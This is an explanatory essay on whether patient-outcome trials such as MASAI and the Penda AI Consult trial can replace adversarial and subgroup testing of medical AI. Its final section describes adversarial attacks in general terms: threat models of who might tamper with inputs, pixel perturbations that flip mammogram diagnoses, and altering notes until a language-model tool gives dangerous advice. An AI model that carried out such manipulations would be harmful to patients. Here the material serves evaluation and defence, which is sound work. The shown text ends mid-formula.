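# Can Patient-Outcome Trials Replace Adversarial and Subgroup Testing of AI?

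## The three kinds of evidence and the case for relying on outcomes

Medical AI systems are computer programs that turn patient data, most often images, into a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 such devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, reported that researchers had tested only three on patient outcomes. To find out whether a system is fit for use, researchers can use it on patients and see whether the patients do better, or they can test the system itself by searching for inputs on which it fails and groups of people on whom it performs badly. Both approaches take time and money, so developers, hospitals and regulators have reason to ask whether one could replace the other.

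Breast screening shows the difference well because researchers have tested its AI systems in all of these ways. A screening programme invites healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Britain, two specialists read each image, and if they disagree, arbitration settles whether to call the woman back for further examination. An AI system can take the second reader's place, sort images into those that need one reader and those that need two, or mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to check.

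### From score to decision

The system gives each mammogram a score, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the system flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so neither figure means much unless the reader knows the threshold.

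Most women screened for breast cancer don't have it, so false alarms outnumber cancers even at a strict threshold. If the top 5% of scores count as positive, slightly under 90% of the flagged mammograms show no cancer, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review of screening images. Out of 10,000 mammograms, 500 would be flagged, and nearly 450 of those would be false alarms. Specificity would still exceed 95%, because those 450 are among more than 9,000 women without cancer.

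A threshold that suits one clinic may not suit another. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set the thresholds of three AI systems on images from Philips machines and applied them to images from GE machines. Cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%. When they applied thresholds set on GE images to Philips images, detection rose by 11% to 33%, but the false positive rate rose more than fivefold for two of the three systems. The women in the two sets were similar in age, breast density and proportion with cancer, so the machines were the more likely cause. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a system and the cases on which it is later used.

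### Three tests of one system

Outcome-based validation tests a system by measuring what happens to the people doctors use it on, usually in a randomised trial. For example, researchers randomly assign women to be screened with or without the AI, then compare the two groups' outcomes. For each woman, let Y(1) be her outcome if the programme uses the AI and Y(0) her outcome if it does not. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the trial. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same woman, but random assignment makes her group independent of her age, her health and everything else about her at the start. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect.

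Genin and Grote (2021) point out in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that randomly assigning patients does not remove every bias. AI trials often involve only a few doctors, and if the more experienced ones happen to work with the AI, the result will overstate what the AI contributes.

The primary endpoint is the one result that researchers design and size a trial to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, whose primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", according to the FDA and US National Institutes of Health definition repeated in ACRP's glossary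 entry *Surrogate Endpoint*. The number of cancers found at screening is a surrogate because an early diagnosis helps a woman only if it changes what happens to her. By the strict definition, the interval cancer rate is also a surrogate, though it is much closer to the harm.

An outcome trial measures whether women do better, on average, when a screening programme uses the AI. Adversarial tests measure whether, and how easily, someone can make the system fail, by deliberately searching for inputs that cause failure, including inputs an attacker could make. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran an early adversarial test on a research model in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a second program to insert cancerous tissue into clear mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The altered images reversed 69.1% of the model's initially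 correct answers, including those for 42 of the 44 cancers it had caught. Five breast radiologists, asked only to tell real images from altered ones, spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

Later results have been less uniform. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), a mammogram model with no special defences showed some resistance to attack. The researchers guessed that the high resolution of the images, 1,024 pixels square, made attacks harder to craft. That may be right for their kind of attack, but higher resolution did not protect the model that Zhou and colleagues built, which failed about as often at 1,728 by 1,408 pixels as at 1,024 by 832. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, still describes cancer-imaging systems as markedly vulnerable to tiny deliberate changes. A stress test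 is a milder test in which researchers change inputs in a planned way, for example by blurring them, without assuming an attacker.

Subgroup analysis means measuring performance or benefit separately for parts of the population. For example, a screening programme might check whether the AI works as well for women with dense breasts, or for women of each ethnicity, as it does overall. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a 2025 study of 306,839 British mammography cases, found that screening with the AI as second reader was at least as good as screening with two human readers, within the set margins, in every age, breast density and ethnic group.

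Smaller studies often have too few cancers to measure the AI's effect reliably in each subgroup. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) began with 50,000 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. On Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than without it. Because that group had only 35 cancers, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 14 points.

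The answer also depends on which groups researchers think to examine. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, published in October 2026, examined women with previous breast surgery or with small metal clips marking a biopsy site. Among cancer-free women with clips, 53% of those with a false alarm were White, compared with 65% of those without a false alarm.

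### The argument from acetaminophen

A hospital that has a good outcome trial might reasonably decline to pay for further testing. The case for this starts from a comparison with drugs, which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, in a passage that Mayo (2022) quotes in *The AI/ML Wars*. There are competing explanations of how acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain, but "we know that it is a safe and effective pain medication" because numerous randomised trials have shown it. They see no reason to treat AI differently. Scientific American's *Nobody Knows How Tylenol Really Works* reports that 52 million Americans use acetaminophen each week, though its mechanism is still unexplained. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone worked out how it acts, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood.

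This argument was originally aimed at the demand that AI systems explain their outputs. Mayo also quotes a 2021 article in *Science* by Babic and colleagues, which criticized the same demand and urged regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. But the argument extends easily to adversarial and subgroup tests. A weakness that a tester finds in a model is like a theory of how a drug works, because both give a reason to expect a certain effect on patients, while a trial measures what happens to them.

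Medicine has learned to trust observed outcomes over theory. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible lowered the risk of the cancer returning, but a series of trials showed that they were wrong. High doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were expected to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in the trial that tested the idea, those who took them developed more cancer and died more often. Promising AI tools have also disappointed. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews in which two fifths of the AI tools that reached clinical trials did no better than standard care.

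Another reason to trust outcomes is that they reflect how doctors use an AI system as well as how the software performs. McCradden and colleagues argue that an AI system, like a drug, produces no benefit on its own. Just as a drug helps at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, in certain patients, an AI system helps as part of a package that includes its threshold, the people doctors use it on, what doctors do with its output, and how someone monitors the results. Testing the software alone leaves out most of that package.

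Warren and colleagues show how much of an AI's apparent benefit can be lost before it reaches patients. They used old images rather than running a trial, but they had pairs of specialists arbitrate the disputed cases as they would at work. Before arbitration, one human reader together with Google's AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice the share that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration the figure was 8.8%, against 5.9% for the two human readers. The specialists had overruled the AI on most of the extra cancers, so a test of the AI by itself would have credited it with many early diagnoses that women would not have received. The specialists sometimes had good reason to overrule it. Among the overruled cancers whose position was on record, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 cases out of 84.

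Doctors can also differ in how they respond to the same advice, which testing the software alone would not reveal. Genin and Grote describe an experiment in which dermatologists used an AI for diagnosing skin cancer. Less experienced doctors tended to accept the AI's diagnosis over their own, even when they had been very confident, and they benefited. Experienced doctors gained only slightly. They rarely gave up a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, and when they did, they tended to be wrong.

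Patient outcomes reflect every error that reaches a patient and does harm, whatever its cause, including causes that no tester thought of. They also weight each error correctly, by how often it happens and how much harm it does. A list of failures from an adversarial test has no such weights and no natural end. For example, a tester may find that a pattern of altered pixels, one that no scanner produces, makes the AI miss a tumour, but no woman is worse off if nobody ever feeds it that pattern. Nor is anyone harmed if the AI overlooks a kind of tumour that the radiologist beside it always catches. On this view, a flaw that never changes an outcome may not matter, and a regulator who holds back a useful system because of such a flaw leaves cancers undetected that the system would have helped find.

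This is a strong argument, and its advocates do not draw the most extreme conclusion from it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam ask for validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", which requires much more than one trial. McCradden and colleagues include performance in subpopulations and continued monitoring in their package. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who oppose the argument outright, call the comparison with drugs misguided in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They note that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because such machines have failure modes that someone must control. This is a weak objection by itself, since a hospital can train its operators and still judge the machine by its results. Their more serious objection is that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. If so,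 we need to know under what conditions a past trial's results apply to future patients.

### Four conditions

The inference looks easy for acetaminophen because the drug nearly meets four conditions, but an AI system may meet all of them or none.

Harms must be frequent enough for researchers to count. Tens of millions of people take acetaminophen every week, so even a rare injury may be noticed. A trial is far smaller. If an AI harms one woman in 100,000, a trial arm of 50,000 women will contain half a case on average, which is too few to detect the harm.

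Relying on outcomes requires that nobody is choosing inputs to cause failure. The failure rate in a mammogram trial predicts the later failure rate only while the images keep coming from ordinary women and ordinary scanners, as they did in the trial. This condition failed for acetaminophen in 1982, when someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules on sale around Chicago and seven people died. The drug's trials gave no information about that danger, and the remedy was tamper-resistant packaging.

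The third condition is that effects are similar across groups. The average treatment effect can favour the AI even if some of the women in the trial do worse with it. McCradden and colleagues rightly say that studies of patient outcomes can reveal whether a system's impact is equitable. But this requires researchers to break the results down by group, so the trial supplies data for subgroup analysis rather than replacing it.

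Finally, the system and its setting must stay the same. Acetaminophen tablets are chemically much alike wherever patients take them, but an AI system may receive a software update, a new threshold or images from another maker's machine. The doctors who use it may also come to trust it more or less than they did during the trial. A new trial after each change would restore the evidence, but Schurz and colleagues consider this impractical because trials cost too much and take too long to run for every combination of AI system, mammography machine and clinic.

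## What a patient-outcome trial measures and how rare a harm it can detect

Statisticians write the average treatment effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average and Y is a patient's outcome. In practice, 1 and 0 stand for two whole ways of running a clinic, one with AI and one without, and the effect holds for those two routines and the people studied.

In the AI arm of the Swedish MASAI trial, Transpara version 1.7.0, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program also rates each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and a region rated 60 or above gives the whole examination a 10. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and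 two read those that scored 10, which the planners expected to be about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the scores and the program's marks on suspicious areas, and they recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is routine in Sweden.

If a hospital raises the cut-off from 60 to 70, or stops recalling the top 1% by default, its Y(1) is a different quantity, which MASAI does not estimate. Y(1) also depends on which women are screened and what equipment is used. The trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) lists the limits the researchers acknowledged: one make of mammography machine, one AI program, one round of screening and no data on race or ethnicity.

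### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two arms and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what radiologists found at screening. Gommers and colleagues then reported the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
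|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The estimated average treatment effect on interval cancers is 1.55 − 1.76 = −0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened. This is a net effect, so it would be the same whether the AI spared 11 women an interval cancer and harmed nobody, or spared 40 and caused radiologists to miss cancers in 29 others.

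The clearest gain was in radiologists' time, with 44.2% fewer readings. Sensitivity also rose by 6.7 percentage points (p = 0.031), but this is weaker evidence of avoided harm than it seems. Sensitivity here is the proportion of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with the AI and 262 of 355 without it. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the 65 extra ones in the AI group are probably cancers that would otherwise have stayed undiagnosed until after the follow-up ended. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement would therefore have remained without any reduction in interval cancers.

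Finding such a cancer early may not help the woman who has it. Genin and Grote raise the same concern about colonoscopy, where AI assistance led doctors to find more very small polyps. The importance of these polyps for preventing cancer is debatable, but finding one is likely to lead to a biopsy or further treatment. MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists working with the AI found more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and 12 of the extra ones were high-grade while none were low-grade. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Earlier diagnosis should produce this pattern, but so would detecting tumours that would never have caused trouble. Longer follow-up is needed to distinguish the two.

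### What "12% fewer" means

A trial can aim to show that a new method is better than the old one, or only that it is not much worse. MASAI was the second kind, called a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decided beforehand to count the trial as a success if the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with the AI than without it. At the control group's rate, this meant they were prepared to accept about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for reducing radiologists' work.

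The ratio of the two rates was 0.88. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, so the trial succeeded. To show that the AI was better, the researchers would have needed an upper end below 1.00.

The "12% fewer" figure comes from a ratio of 0.88. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no change. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. The p-value was 0.41, so two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this wide about four times in ten.

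Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is true of the women in the trial (82 cancers against 93). A radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) went further and called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement provided by the AI. MASAI does not establish that. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall, wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority", and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction nonsignificant.

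A hospital can fairly say that the AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers and that the true rate is unlikely to be more than 18% higher with the AI than without it. The 12% reduction is the best single estimate from these data, but the hospital would need results from a far larger trial before it could claim that the AI prevents one interval cancer in eight.

### The version that doctors can buy

When Gommers and colleagues published their results in January 2026, doctors had been able to use a newer version of Transpara, 2.1, since December 2024. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, which included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers.

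Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Among women whom radiologists had recalled for a false alarm, the share scoring 10 also rose, from 25.2% to 31.4%. For interval cancers, which MASAI's primary endpoint counts, the share hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 cancers rose to a 10 and 24 dropped below it. Eleven screen-detected cancers that scored 10 under version 1.7 scored lower under version 2.1. In MASAI's workflow, one radiologist instead of two would have read those eleven mammograms.

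Larsen and colleagues think the new version might find even more cancers than the version used in MASAI, but they call its net benefit in practice unknown. This uncertainty remains even if MASAI's result is correct, because the trial measured the effect of version 1.7.0. Anyone who applies the result to version 2.1 is relying on a software test that compared scores on old images.

### Doctors as part of the treatment

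A trial tests a system together with the people who use it, and they are harder to keep constant than the software version. Genin and Grote based their warning about small numbers of doctors on the seven randomised trials of medical AI that they reviewed in 2021. One trial had four doctors, three had six and one had eight. Reports often did not make clear how the researchers had assigned doctors to the two arms, or whether the doctors in each arm had similar experience.

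Randomisation balances groups only on average, so a small trial can easily end up with unbalanced ones. If a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and researchers pick three of the six at random to work with the AI, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. Genin and Grote prefer a design in which each doctor sees some patients with the AI and some without, assigned at random, so that researchers can compare each doctor's results under both conditions. This removes the imbalance but has a drawback that they do not discuss at length. A doctor who learns something from the AI in the morning will still know it when treating a patient without the AI in the afternoon, which will shrink the measured difference.

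Doctors may also behave differently because they know researchers are comparing them with a machine. Some may work harder to compete, and others may relax and rely on the AI. MASAI's radiologists knew which arm each woman was in, so either reaction is possible there. One colonoscopy team tried to solve the problem with a sham system that drew alert boxes around bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. A senior colleague watched a second screen and pointed out each alert with a laser, so the operating doctor could not tell which system was running. Genin and Grote think this made matters worse, because the trial compared doctors helped by AI with doctors distracted by false alerts, and a useless AI might look good by comparison.

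Even a perfectly balanced trial measures outcomes only while it runs. Doctors who are new to a system don't yet know how severely it grades disease or when to distrust it. Junior doctors who train with it may never develop the skills that the trial's senior doctors had. Genin and Grote recommend trials long enough for the novelty to wear off. They also want researchers to find out how the AI changed doctors' decisions, because an improvement is hard to transfer to another clinic if nobody can trace it to a change in diagnosis or treatment.

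### Bounding a harm that nobody saw

Trial reports often say that no serious harm occurred. How much comfort this gives depends on the number of patients, and the calculation is short. Suppose a harm strikes each patient independently with probability p. The chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the largest p that still fits the data is the one that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

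(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the risk is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, for any series of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators also rely on it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

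If none of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI arm suffered a particular kind of injury, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 17,700. Norway's breast screening programme sees about 250,000 women a year, so an injury at that rate would affect about 14 of them annually. An AI arm the size of MASAI's would have a 5% chance of including no cases.

The bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses, and it assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. With AI, the cause of a harm is also hard to recognise. A cancer that a radiologist missed because the AI scored it low looks like one that a radiologist would have missed anyway. Researchers cannot count such cases one by one, so they have to compare how often the harm occurs in each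 arm, which takes many more patients.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Let p₀ be the true rate of some bad outcome without the AI and p₁ the rate with it, and put n patients in each arm. The difference between the observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no effect. Power is the probability of reaching that mark when the effect is real. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. To have 80% power, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero. Setting |p₀ − p₁| equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

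n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

*Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* sets out the same reasoning in general form.

Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of a clinic's patients, and an AI would lower this to 1.7%. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0167 = 0.0363, and the squared difference is 0.003² = 0.000009. The first factor is about 7.85, so n is roughly 31,700 patients in each arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small effect requires many patients.

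| Change in the rate of a bad outcome | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|
| From 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| From 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,700 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| From 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, as observed in MASAI | 590,000 |

Confirming MASAI's 12% would take eleven times as many women as the trial had, or nearly five years of all the screening in Norway (last row). In the row above, an AI doubles the frequency of a serious injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A trial with 200,000 patients in each arm would be more likely than not to detect that increase, but its chance of doing so would fall short of the usual standard. A trial of ordinary size would have almost no chance of detecting it, and a comparison within one subgroup would include even fewer patients.

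These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. When researchers randomise doctors or clinics, patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 90 patients per doctor, a ρ of just under 0.006 increases the required sample size by half, from 31,700 to about 47,500 per arm.

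### The Penda trial

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the officer's notes during the consultation. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, and the officer may ignore the result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

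The investigators randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, because they judged that officers could not realistically switch between the two without carrying over what they had learned. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which arm a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14, and two physicians independently judged each reported event.

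This combined endpoint weakens the claim that patient outcomes give each error its proper weight, because it counts a death and a return visit for a lingering cough as one failure each. Counting only deaths and hospital admissions would have required a much larger trial, because both are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which endpoint to use for a general-purpose tool in such a broad field.

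#### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). On these raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But the main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The most likely explanation is that the split between the two arms varied widely from clinic to clinic. The adjusted analysis accounts for which clinic patients attended and which officer they saw, but the raw counts do not. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 in the AI arm and 585 in the other. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients were in the AI arm, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is.

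This can reverse a result. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that without the tool treatment fails for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both, to 3% and 0.75%. With the real patient numbers, the AI arm would have about 33 failures among 1,178 patients (2.8%), and the control arm would have about 22 among 986 (2.2%). The tool would appear harmful in the combined results even though it helps at each clinic.

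The clinic-by-clinic analysis fits this account, since the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which weakens this support. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it does not show a benefit, because its interval includes 1.00 and the data therefore also fit no effect. There were slightly more treatment failures in the AI arm, and only the adjusted estimate favors the tool, but NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported that failures had decreased, though not significantly. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and they conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

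The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners wanted 80% power to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The formula gives 2,300 patients per arm, or about 7,700 in total after allowing for clustering and patients lost to follow-up. The planners aimed for 9,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered an extension to look for a reduction in hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after learning that it might take more than 100,000 patients.

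#### Better notes

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations preferred the notes of officers who had the tool. With the tool, the odds were 1.74 times as high for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for an appropriate treatment plan. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, with an almost identical tool, also found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

From these results alone, one might have expected a clear drop in treatment failures. Part of the gap may arise because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better note may partly reflect text from GPT-4o that did not change what the officer did for the patient. Prescribing for fever and malaria did not measurably improve. Better decisions may also have helped patients, but too little or too late for a two-week trial of this size to detect. Penda's clinics already had regular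 audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement than there might be elsewhere.

#### No serious harm attributed to the tool

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. With no such event among the 4,693 patients in the AI arm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,560 on the rate of serious harm from the tool. Clustering raises that bound. If the planners' design effect of 1.5 also applies to rare harms, the AI arm was equivalent to about 3,100 independent patients, and the bound is closer to 1 in 1,040. At that rate, the tool could seriously harm up to 38 patients in a network that handles 40,000 visits.

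Fourteen patients in the AI arm died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control arm. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might prevent most such events or nearly double them. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom bad advice could do the most damage.

Agweyu and colleagues state in their summary that the tool "was safe" in this trial, but their results support the more careful account in their discussion. There they point out that the trial lacked the power to detect rare severe events, that it had no preset safety margin like the one MASAI used for interval cancers, and that readers should not take the absence of a difference as evidence that the two arms were equally safe.

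The trial tested AI Consult 2.0 with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o in one private network of urban clinics, and the paper presents the result as a benchmark for its time. It says newer models are expected to reason better and have better safety filters. That is reasonable, but the trial gives no evidence for it, and a clinic that switches to a newer model has a new Y(1).

### Errors in the advice itself

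The Penda researchers also had a panel review 1,000 pieces of the tool's advice that had come with a red alert. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Of those 42, 11 got the worst rating.

In the same trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients but found 42 faulty outputs among 1,000 red alerts. These findings are compatible because bad advice injures a patient only if the officer acts on it and the consequences are serious. The 4.2% is also not the tool's overall error rate, since red alerts are a special class of output.

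The panel's other ratings make it hard to rely on the officers as a filter. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decision about whether to follow it clinically justified in only 28.4%. Since the panel considered most of the advice good, the officers must often have failed to follow good advice without sufficient reason. Officers who do that may not be much better at spotting bad advice. Following a few thousand patients for 14 days cannot show how often a faulty red alert will eventually hurt someone, but reading 1,000 outputs was enough to show that faulty red alerts are fairly common.

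Researchers who run AI trials are supposed to do this kind of review. CONSORT-AI, the AI extension of the widely used CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials, directs them to describe cases in which the system failed or misled clinicians, as Genin and Grote note. Agweyu and colleagues followed this guidance. In breast screening, the research literature has tended to give less detail. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 examinations. Five reported the AI's errors as false negative and false positive rates, one reported where the AI had put false marks on the image, and only one mentioned technical failures. Some of the seven studies were retrospective, so CONSORT-AI does not apply to them, and the review is only indirect evidence of how well trials comply. A hospital can learn from a false negative rate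 how often the AI missed cancers, but not what those cancers had in common.

The Penda team has published the full instructions that AI Consult gives to GPT-4o, and it plans to release the anonymised notes and the tool's responses for the 2,000 consultations that the panel reviewed in depth. Outside researchers can also apply to use a working copy of the system and try it on cases that never came up in the trial. Access costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month.

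## What adversarial tests find that trials do not

Outside researchers who get a working copy of AI Consult can choose its inputs, which was not possible in its trial. The clinical officers in the trial typed notes about whoever came to the clinic. In an adversarial test, a researcher can invent a patient and systematically change one line of the notes until the tool gives dangerous advice.

### How a tester looks for failures

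The tester begins with a threat model, which states who might interfere with the system, what they can change, how much they know about its workings and what they want. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security risks in healthcare AI, suggests that a patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes financial motives for doctors, insurers and drug companies. Later work on language models also considers criminals who tamper with messages and people who plant false text online.

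| Who | What they can change | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their account of their symptoms, files they bring | A particular diagnosis, or none |
| Doctor or clinic | Images and billing codes they submit | Payment for unnecessary procedures |
| Insurer | Images on their way to an approval system | Fewer procedures to pay for |
| Drug company | Scans that measure a trial's endpoint | A positive result |
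| Outside criminal | Messages and files in transit | Ransom or sabotage |
| Anyone who publishes online | Text that a model later learns from | Wider belief in a false claim |

The threat model also limits how much the attacker may change the input, since anyone can make a system miss a cancer by replacing the image with a blank one. The tester then searches within that limit for changes that make the system fail. With full access to the model, the tester can calculate for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards a wrong answer. Without that access, the tester can build a similar model, attack it and check whether the same inputs also make the original fail. The result is a success rate, the share of inputs for which the search finds a change that causes a failure.

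In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to a model that predicts whether a person could see a faint object in a CT scan of a plastic test block. The model helps hospitals choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images, and does not diagnose patients. The imagined attacker knew the whole model, could change every pixel slightly and wanted any wrong answer. A fast search made the model misclassify up to 75% of the images, with changes that people could not see. A slower search for the smallest change that works succeeded about half the time. After the researchers retrained the model on altered images, the slower search succeeded 7% of the time, and the model's ordinary performance did not drop.

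The 7% applies only to that search, and a cleverer one might do better. An adversarial test can prove that a failure exists but not that none remain. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which researchers quickly broke a series of promising defences that had looked sound under earlier attacks.

### The average and the worst case

Let f be the system, x an input such as a mammogram, y the correct answer, and L the loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the system's answer is. Testing a system on patients as they arrive samples the average loss:

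E[L(f(x), y)]

A trial counts patients' outcomes instead of the software's errors, but it also averages over whoever turns up. An adversarial test looks for the worst-case loss on each input:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

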